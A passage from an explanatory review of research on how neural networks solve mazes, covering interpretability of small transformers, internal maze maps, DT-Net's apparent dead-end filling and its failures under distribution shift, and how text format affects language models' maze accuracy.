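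Next, Spies and colleagues looked for the connections in the residual stream after the first layer. The stream is a list of 512 numbers, but a transformer can use it to represent more than 512 features, so a single number may contribute to many of them. To separate the features, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts the 512 numbers into a list four times as long and then reconstructs the originals. Training penalizes activity in the longer list, so most of its entries stay at zero and each active one is more likely to have a clear meaning. On average, about 21 entries were active at a time for Terry and 28 for Stan. Replacing the original numbers with the reconstruction hardly affected either model's output, so the autoencoder had kept the information the model used.

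Terry had one feature for each connection. Stan used two, one specific to the connection and a general one that was active at semicolons for all connections. This may explain why earlier attempts to edit maps using linear probes failed in models with learned positions, because the direction a probe found would have changed the general feature as well.

The researchers also tested whether the attention heads produced these features. When they replaced a head's output at the semicolon with its average over mazes without the connection, the corresponding features changed. In Stan, the heads were again divided between even and odd cells. Terry's features also changed, but there was no clear division between its heads.

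### Switching connections on and off

The main experiment changed the features but not the text. To add a connection, the researchers set its feature at every semicolon in the sequence to the highest value they had observed for it. To remove one, they set its feature to zero. If the model uses the map, its path should change as though the maze had changed.

In the 3×3 example, switching on the feature for the connection between (1,1) and (2,1) should shorten the path from six moves to four, even though the text doesn't include that connection. In one case, the researchers switched on Terry's feature 250, which represents the connection between (1,2) and (1,3), and Terry's path went through the new opening. They repeated the test on 200 mazes for each connection and counted only those where the model's original path was correct.

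This is much stronger evidence than the probes provided, because the researchers changed only the internal map and the path changed with it. The test is also demanding, because adding a connection to a spanning tree creates a cycle, and neither model had trained on mazes with cycles.

Adding connections worked more often than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models may rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Another possible reason is that the removed connection is still in the text, so later layers could find it by attending directly to the two cells. Nothing in the text contradicts an added connection, because the format never mentions walls.

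For Stan, additions succeeded in 35% of cases and removals never did, but the comparison isn't fair. The removal test started with a maze that had one connection too many, and Stan couldn't solve mazes with more connections than it had seen in training, so it failed before the removal could make any difference. The evidence for the asymmetry therefore comes mainly from Terry.

### Longer inputs and the role of the format

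Stan fails on longer inputs because of its position embeddings. It has 512 of them, but training only adjusts those for positions that occur in the training texts. The later positions in a longer text therefore have embeddings that are still largely arbitrary. Of all the models the group trained, only those with rotary embeddings could solve any longer mazes. Rotary embeddings represent the distance between two tokens in the same way wherever the tokens appear in the text.

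Even within the range seen in training, Stan depended on absolute position. In the 6×6 examples the researchers examined, its heads attended one and three tokens back until about position 100, then switched to five and seven tokens back, where the cells of the previous connection are. The connection list of a 5×5 tree ends near position 100, so only 6×6 mazes in the training data had semicolons beyond that point, which may explain the switch.

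The successful additions show that the limit isn't entirely in how Stan finds paths. Adding a feature gave Stan more connections than any training maze had, without lengthening the text, and Stan could still use the new connection in about a third of cases. It failed when the extra connection was in the text instead.

The text format made much of this analysis possible. Every cell is a single token and every connection ends with a semicolon, so the researchers could look for each connection at its semicolon and compare these positions across thousands of mazes. This regularity may also have shaped what the models learned, because a semicolon that always comes right after the two cells is a convenient place to combine them. If the list had no separators, or gave walls instead of connections, a transformer would have to store its map elsewhere, perhaps at the cell tokens.

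Neither study tested this by training otherwise identical models on different formats. In the 2025 library paper, Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite the Stan and Terry results as a sign that transformers may use separator tokens for steps of reasoning. This possibility is one reason the library now has so many text formats. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used mazes from the same library in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* and found that commercial language models are also sensitive to the format.

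The training task also affects the kind of map a model forms. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-2, an older language model, on 4×4 grids whose cells had random two-letter names. The version trained to predict the next step of random walks had computed its position so completely by layer 8 that the researchers could delete all the earlier compass directions without affecting its answers. Versions trained to produce shortest paths depended on those directions through all twelve layers.

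This is compatible with the maze results because the tasks differ. Terry also trained on shortest paths and did form a map, but a maze text contains every cell's coordinates and every connection, so the model only has to collect them. In the GPT-2 experiment, the model had to infer the layout from a walk.

### Did the transformers search?

Both maze studies found where the models store connections, and the second showed that the path depends on this information. Neither identified a search algorithm, and how the models get from these connections to a path remains unexplained. When UnSearch proposed its follow-up project, it still left open whether transformers have internal search or goal representations.

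The mazes in the follow-up study may not require search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) argues that genuine search is largely unnecessary on trees, because there is at most one path between two points. A solver could instead wall off dead ends. In the 3×3 maze, the dead ends other than the start are (0,2) and (2,0), and walling off both leaves exactly the seven cells of the solution. In a larger tree, repeating this would eventually leave only the path, without the solver having to compare routes. This weakens UnSearch's assumption that solving mazes robustly requires some kind of internal search, at least for mazes without cycles.

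In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 8 million parameters on 100,000 RDFS mazes of each size, using maze-dataset's generation method. Models trained to predict the next token solved every 5×5 test maze, but only 45.2% at 10×10 and 20.6% at 20×20. Other models, trained to predict randomly hidden tokens from the remaining ones, both earlier and later, solved every test maze up to 20×20 and 93.8% at 30×30. The two groups also differed in architecture, although the next-token models used the design that worked better for that training. The paper cites the 2023 study as evidence that a transformer can represent a maze and still struggle to plan a route through it.

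Researchers have identified path-finding procedures in transformers trained on other graphs. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found one in small models trained to determine which points of a graph are connected. For each point, the model stores the set of points reachable from it, and successive layers merge these sets. If each merge doubles the reach, three merges cover paths of up to eight steps, more than the six moves in the 3×3 maze. The models still struggled with larger graphs, even when the researchers increased model size. *Spectral Journey* (2025) reports a different method for finding shortest paths on small graphs, based on distances between learned representations of the edges.

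*From Memories to Maps* (2025) looked directly for planning in transformers that learn to navigate from records of earlier exploration. The study checked whether the model used information about the places between its current position and the goal when it chose a step, and also removed those places from the model's memory. It concluded that the model didn't rely on planning a path to the goal.

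## How do maze solvers cope when the mazes or the format change?

A change to the mazes that looks small can hurt a network's performance more than one that looks large. DT-Net, an image network trained on mazes of 25 cells, solved every test maze of up to 2,500 cells, but it failed more than a quarter of the small ones once the start could have several exits. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) found this by using maze-dataset to change one property of the test mazes at a time. Two of them, Brandon Knutson and Ivanitskiy, helped develop the library. Their paper, *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026.

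### Networks that can keep iterating

The study tested two networks trained in 2022, DT-Net by Bansal and colleagues and PI-Net by Anil and colleagues. Each network takes a picture of a maze and returns a black-and-white picture with the path in white. Each has about 780,000 parameters and trained on the same 50,000 mazes from the easy-to-hard collection. These 9×9 mazes have a 5×5 lattice, and all are RDFS spanning trees whose paths start at a dead end.

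Most image networks pass a picture through a fixed series of layers. DT-Net applies the same block of layers, T, again and again. Each iteration combines the previous internal state u with the original picture d:

uⱼ = T(uⱼ₋₁, d)

A separate output part turns the last state into an answer. Since every iteration uses the same block, an experimenter can run more iterations on a harder maze without retraining. PI-Net uses a numerical solver to look for a fixed point, a state u that another iteration would leave unchanged, so that u = T(u, d).

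An answer counted as correct only if it was a valid path of the shortest possible length.

### Larger mazes, more exits and cycles

For the first shift, Knutson and colleagues used 100 mazes at each of ten sizes, from 9×9 to 99×99 pixels. DT-Net solved all 1,000 mazes with 3,000 iterations. PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller mazes but became less accurate above 59×59, and it did no better with 3,000 iterations than with 1,000. PI-Net's results also depend on its solver's memory limit. It failed every 49×49 maze with a limit of 40 stored states, which appears to have been the original setting, so the team raised the limit to 1,000.

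DT-Net's result differs greatly from that of the text transformer jirpy, which did much worse when the lattice grew by a single row and column. Architecture probably explains much of the difference. DT-Net is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in a picture, so a larger maze mostly gives it more of the same local patterns, while jirpy receives a longer text with unfamiliar cells.

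The second shift removed the rule that the start must be a dead end, so it could be almost any cell. Both networks had solved every 9×9 maze with a dead-end start, but without the rule DT-Net solved only 72% and PI-Net 94%. Some of these starts were still dead ends by chance, so DT-Net must have failed on more than 28% of the other mazes. The failure rate stayed roughly the same as the mazes grew, and extra iterations didn't lower it. Many of the mistakes were in the start cell or right next to it. Some answers were wrong by only a pixel or two, while others were missing large parts of the path.

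Both networks did worse the more exits the start had. In the 3×3 example, the start at (1,0) has one open neighbour, but a start at (1,1) would have two and a start at (1,2) would have three. Inui, Konishi and Kawahara (2026), in *Invariant-Measure Reasoners*, ran DT-Net again on 1,000 mazes of the same ten sizes and sorted the results by this number. DT-Net solved every maze with one open neighbour at the start. For the others, the researchers checked whether its answer stayed the same from iteration 4,900 to iteration 5,000:

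| Open neighbours at the start | Correct throughout | Same wrong answer throughout | Answer changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 76.6% | 17.3% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 25.3% | 57.9% | 16.8% |

Only one maze had a start with four open neighbours, and DT-Net got it wrong.

The third shift used RDFS with percolation to add cycles. Both networks' accuracy dropped rapidly as soon as p rose above zero. DT-Net's answers no longer changed after 30 iterations, so more computation didn't help here either.

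### Did DT-Net learn dead-end filling?

DT-Net's mistakes on mazes with cycles suggest that it uses dead-end filling, a method that walls off dead ends, other than the start and the end, until none remain. Its answers kept the cycles, and dead-end filling fails in the same way.

In the 3×3 example, it fills (0,2) and (2,0) and stops with the correct path. If the wall between (1,1) and (2,1) is opened, the shortest path takes four moves and no longer needs (1,2) and (2,2). But neither of those cells is a dead end, because they now belong to a cycle, so dead-end filling keeps both routes:

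```
Shortest path     Dead-end filling
   #######           #######
   #XXX###           #XXX###
   #X#X###           #X#X###
   #S#X###           #S#XXX#
   ###X###           ###X#X#
   ###E###           ###EXX#
   #######           #######
```

Here `#` marks every pixel outside the answer, whether or not it was a wall.

Knutson and colleagues compared DT-Net's output with that of dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolation values, all starting at a dead end. The two agreed on 98.8% of the mazes. Agreement on spanning trees is weak evidence that DT-Net behaves like dead-end filling, because dead-end filling always solves them correctly and so would match any other correct solver. The mazes with cycles are better evidence, since DT-Net gave the same wrong answers as dead-end filling. PI-Net agreed with dead-end filling much less often, but mainly because its answers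 were missing a few stretches of the dead-end filling output.

Dead-end filling works on any tree, however many exits the start has, so DT-Net's failures with several exits count against the claim that it learned this method. For example, if the start in the 3×3 maze moves to (1,1), the method fills (1,0), (0,0) and (0,1) in that order, along with the two earlier dead ends, and leaves the correct path. DT-Net often fails on mazes like this. In training, the start's only open neighbour was always on the path, so the network could do well by favouring cells next to the start. That would fit where many of the errors occur, though the study didn't test this explanation.

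Knutson and colleagues conclude that DT-Net has learned dead-end filling only approximately. Identical outputs don't prove that the network takes the same steps, although they cite earlier work by Schwarzschild and colleagues as some evidence that it does. Knutson and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization, the problem seen in CoinRun, may explain the failures on cycles. On the training mazes, "find the shortest path" and "remove the dead ends" give the same answer, so training couldn't favour one over the other.

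The researchers concede that it is debatable what counts as learning an algorithm and which shifts a solver should reasonably handle. Cycles are arguably an unfair test, because no training maze had two routes, so nothing in the training data indicated that the shorter one was correct. The extra exits are a fairer test because they leave the task unchanged, with one route and one right answer.

### States that never settle

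Researchers had attributed the success of such networks to their internal state converging to a fixed point. PI-Net's state converged in every maze. DT-Net's state usually ended up alternating between two points, and occasionally between two loops, yet its answers on mazes with a dead-end start were all correct. A program that runs DT-Net until its state stops changing would therefore never stop on most of these mazes.

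Knutson and colleagues found no link between this behaviour and accuracy, but they looked only at trees with a dead-end start. With several exits, DT-Net's answer sometimes keeps changing, as the table above shows. Inui and colleagues addressed this by averaging the output over all iterations and retraining only the output part, using ordinary 9×9 mazes. The answer then kept changing in only 0.4% of mazes with two exits and 1.4% of those with three. But the share of mazes with a stable correct answer rose only to 84.5% and 28.4%, so changing answers account for few of the failures.

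### Training on mazes with cycles

An obvious remedy is to include cycles in the training data, so Knutson and colleagues trained new copies of DT-Net on 9×9 mazes with different percolation values. They replaced PI-Net, whose training code was hard to adapt, with IT-Net, a simpler network of the same type. For comparison, they also trained FF-Net, an ordinary network with 30 fixed layers that cannot use extra iterations.

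Raising the percolation probability p for the training mazes from 0 to 0.01 produced a surprisingly large jump in accuracy across all the test mazes, especially for DT-Net. The paper attributes this to cycles in "even a tiny fraction" of the training mazes, but that fraction is about 15%. A spanning tree on a 5×5 lattice leaves 16 walls, and percolation opens each one with probability 0.01, so the chance of at least one cycle is 1 − 0.99¹⁶. Of the 90,000 training mazes, more than 13,000 would therefore have a cycle.

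As training p rose, overall accuracy increased, but the networks became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. The DT-Net trained on mazes without cycles was still the one that solved larger trees perfectly. Larger mazes also have more cycles at the same p. At p = 0.01, percolation opens an average of 0.16 walls in a 9×9-pixel maze and almost six in a 49×49 one, so a network whose training mazes rarely had two cycles may be tested on mazes with several.

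Knutson and colleagues suggest that the jump at p = 0.01 may mean DT-Net switched to a different kind of algorithm that can handle cycles, but they couldn't identify it. The retrained networks' mistakes followed no clear pattern, except that accuracy fell as the test mazes became less like the training mazes. DT-Net and IT-Net generalized about equally well despite their different designs, which suggests that the variety of the training mazes mattered more than the choice of network.

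### The same maze as a list and as a picture

Other groups have used the library mainly to compare model types and training methods. The 2025 paper by Ivanitskiy and colleagues lists nine papers from outside the team, two of which are versions of the same work. They include work on planning with images and a benchmark for reasoning about videos.

Li and colleagues used it to test whether a language model's success depends on how the maze is written. They generated 50 mazes at each size from 5×5 to 9×9 cells, using RDFS with percolation at p = 0.2 and placing the start and end in opposite corners. Each model received every maze both as a connection list and as a grid of characters showing walls and open spaces. These are the accuracies when the prompt told the model to reason step by step before answering, without giving it any solved examples:

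| Model | 5×5 list | 5×5 grid | 7×7 list | 7×7 grid | 9×9 list | 9×9 grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 34% | 80% | 16% | 42% | 14% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78% | 26% | 60% | 8% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 40% | 14% | 24% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 32% | 24% | 16% | 8% | 12% |

Three of the four models did much better with the list than with the grid. Adding three or five solved examples to the prompt didn't close the gap. With five examples, Gemini still scored 80% on 5×5 mazes given as lists and 34% on those given as grids.

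However, the advantage of the list depended on the prompt. With a plain request for the path, Gemini solved 8% of the 5×5 mazes presented as lists and 34% of those presented as grids. With a third prompt, which requested the path first and an explanation afterwards, it solved 78% of the lists. An explanation written after the answer can't help to find it, so perhaps the models didn't follow the requested order, or the plain prompt made them less likely to reason at all.

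An answer counted as correct only if it matched one stored path exactly, but mazes with cycles can have several shortest paths. The scores therefore probably understate accuracy, perhaps more so on larger mazes, since percolation at p = 0.2 creates cycles by opening about three walls in a 5×5 maze and 13 in a 9×9 one. The strict scoring can't easily explain the gap between formats, because both used the same mazes.

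GPT-5-mini's results are harder to interpret. In a separate test with connection lists, it had to judge which of two cells was closer to a third along the maze's passages. It answered all four questions correctly for each of the 50 5×5 mazes, so it could evidently read the lists, and its 30% score for writing out paths may partly reflect the scoring or the way it wrote its answers. The grid scores are also strikingly similar across four models, so some feature of the grid test itself may have held them all back. The study tested 2025 models, which are well behind the best current ones, so it is better evidence that format can matter than of what language models can do now.

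Li and colleagues also trained versions of T5, an older text transformer, on 8,000 mazes of a single size. The version trained on 5×5 mazes solved 80.6% of new 5×5 mazes, 40.7% at 6×6 and 9.3% at 9×9. Training on larger mazes transferred well to smaller ones. The version trained on 9×9 mazes solved 53.7% at that size and 77.8% at 5×5, almost as many as the version trained on 5×5 mazes.

Nolte and colleagues trained next-token transformers on mazes of each size, so the decline they found shows that larger mazes are harder to learn and is not evidence of how the models handle distribution shift.

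### Long corridors and the order of answers

Masked diffusion models learn by filling in hidden tokens, as the more successful of Nolte and colleagues' models did. To answer, such a model starts with every position hidden and reveals them one at a time, usually beginning where it is most confident. *The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) examined whether this order suits mazes. Its generator follows the maze task in the 2023 library preprint, with RDFS trees on a 10×10 lattice. The model labels each open position as on or off the path.

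The researchers sorted the test mazes by the length of their longest corridor, the longest stretch of the solution without a fork. In the middle of a long corridor, the nearby cells don't show whether it leads to the target or to a dead end. All the mazes came from the same generator, so the training mazes also had long corridors, though rarely.

Kim and No trained a small model of 1.3 million parameters on 10,000 mazes in three ways. The standard method hides positions at random. PAPL, a variant, gives extra weight to predictions the model already finds easy, and PUMA trains on partly completed answers in which the most confident positions come first. They then had each model answer in two orders, its own order of confidence and the order in which dead-end filling would remove the cells:

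| Training | Corridor of 4 or more, by confidence | Corridor of 60 or more, by confidence | Corridor of 60 or more, dead ends first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random hiding | 99.3% | 93.0% | 100% |
| PAPL | 90.3% | 56.0% | 100% |
| PUMA | 87.1% | 67.5% | 98.5% |

The same trained models therefore solved nearly all the hardest mazes when they labelled the dead ends first. That order reveals much of the solution, though, because the program that works it out beforehand has to separate the path from everything else. The model still has to write the labels, but it can decide each one from the cells next to it. Labelling dead ends first isn't always better, either. With random hiding and corridors of at least 20, it gave 94.3% accuracy, compared with 99.0% when the model labelled cells in order of confidence.

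The training method also affected which mistakes the models made. In the failures that Kim and No analyzed, the models trained with PAPL and PUMA nearly always removed part of the true path, while the model trained with random hiding usually added a branch that wasn't part of the path.
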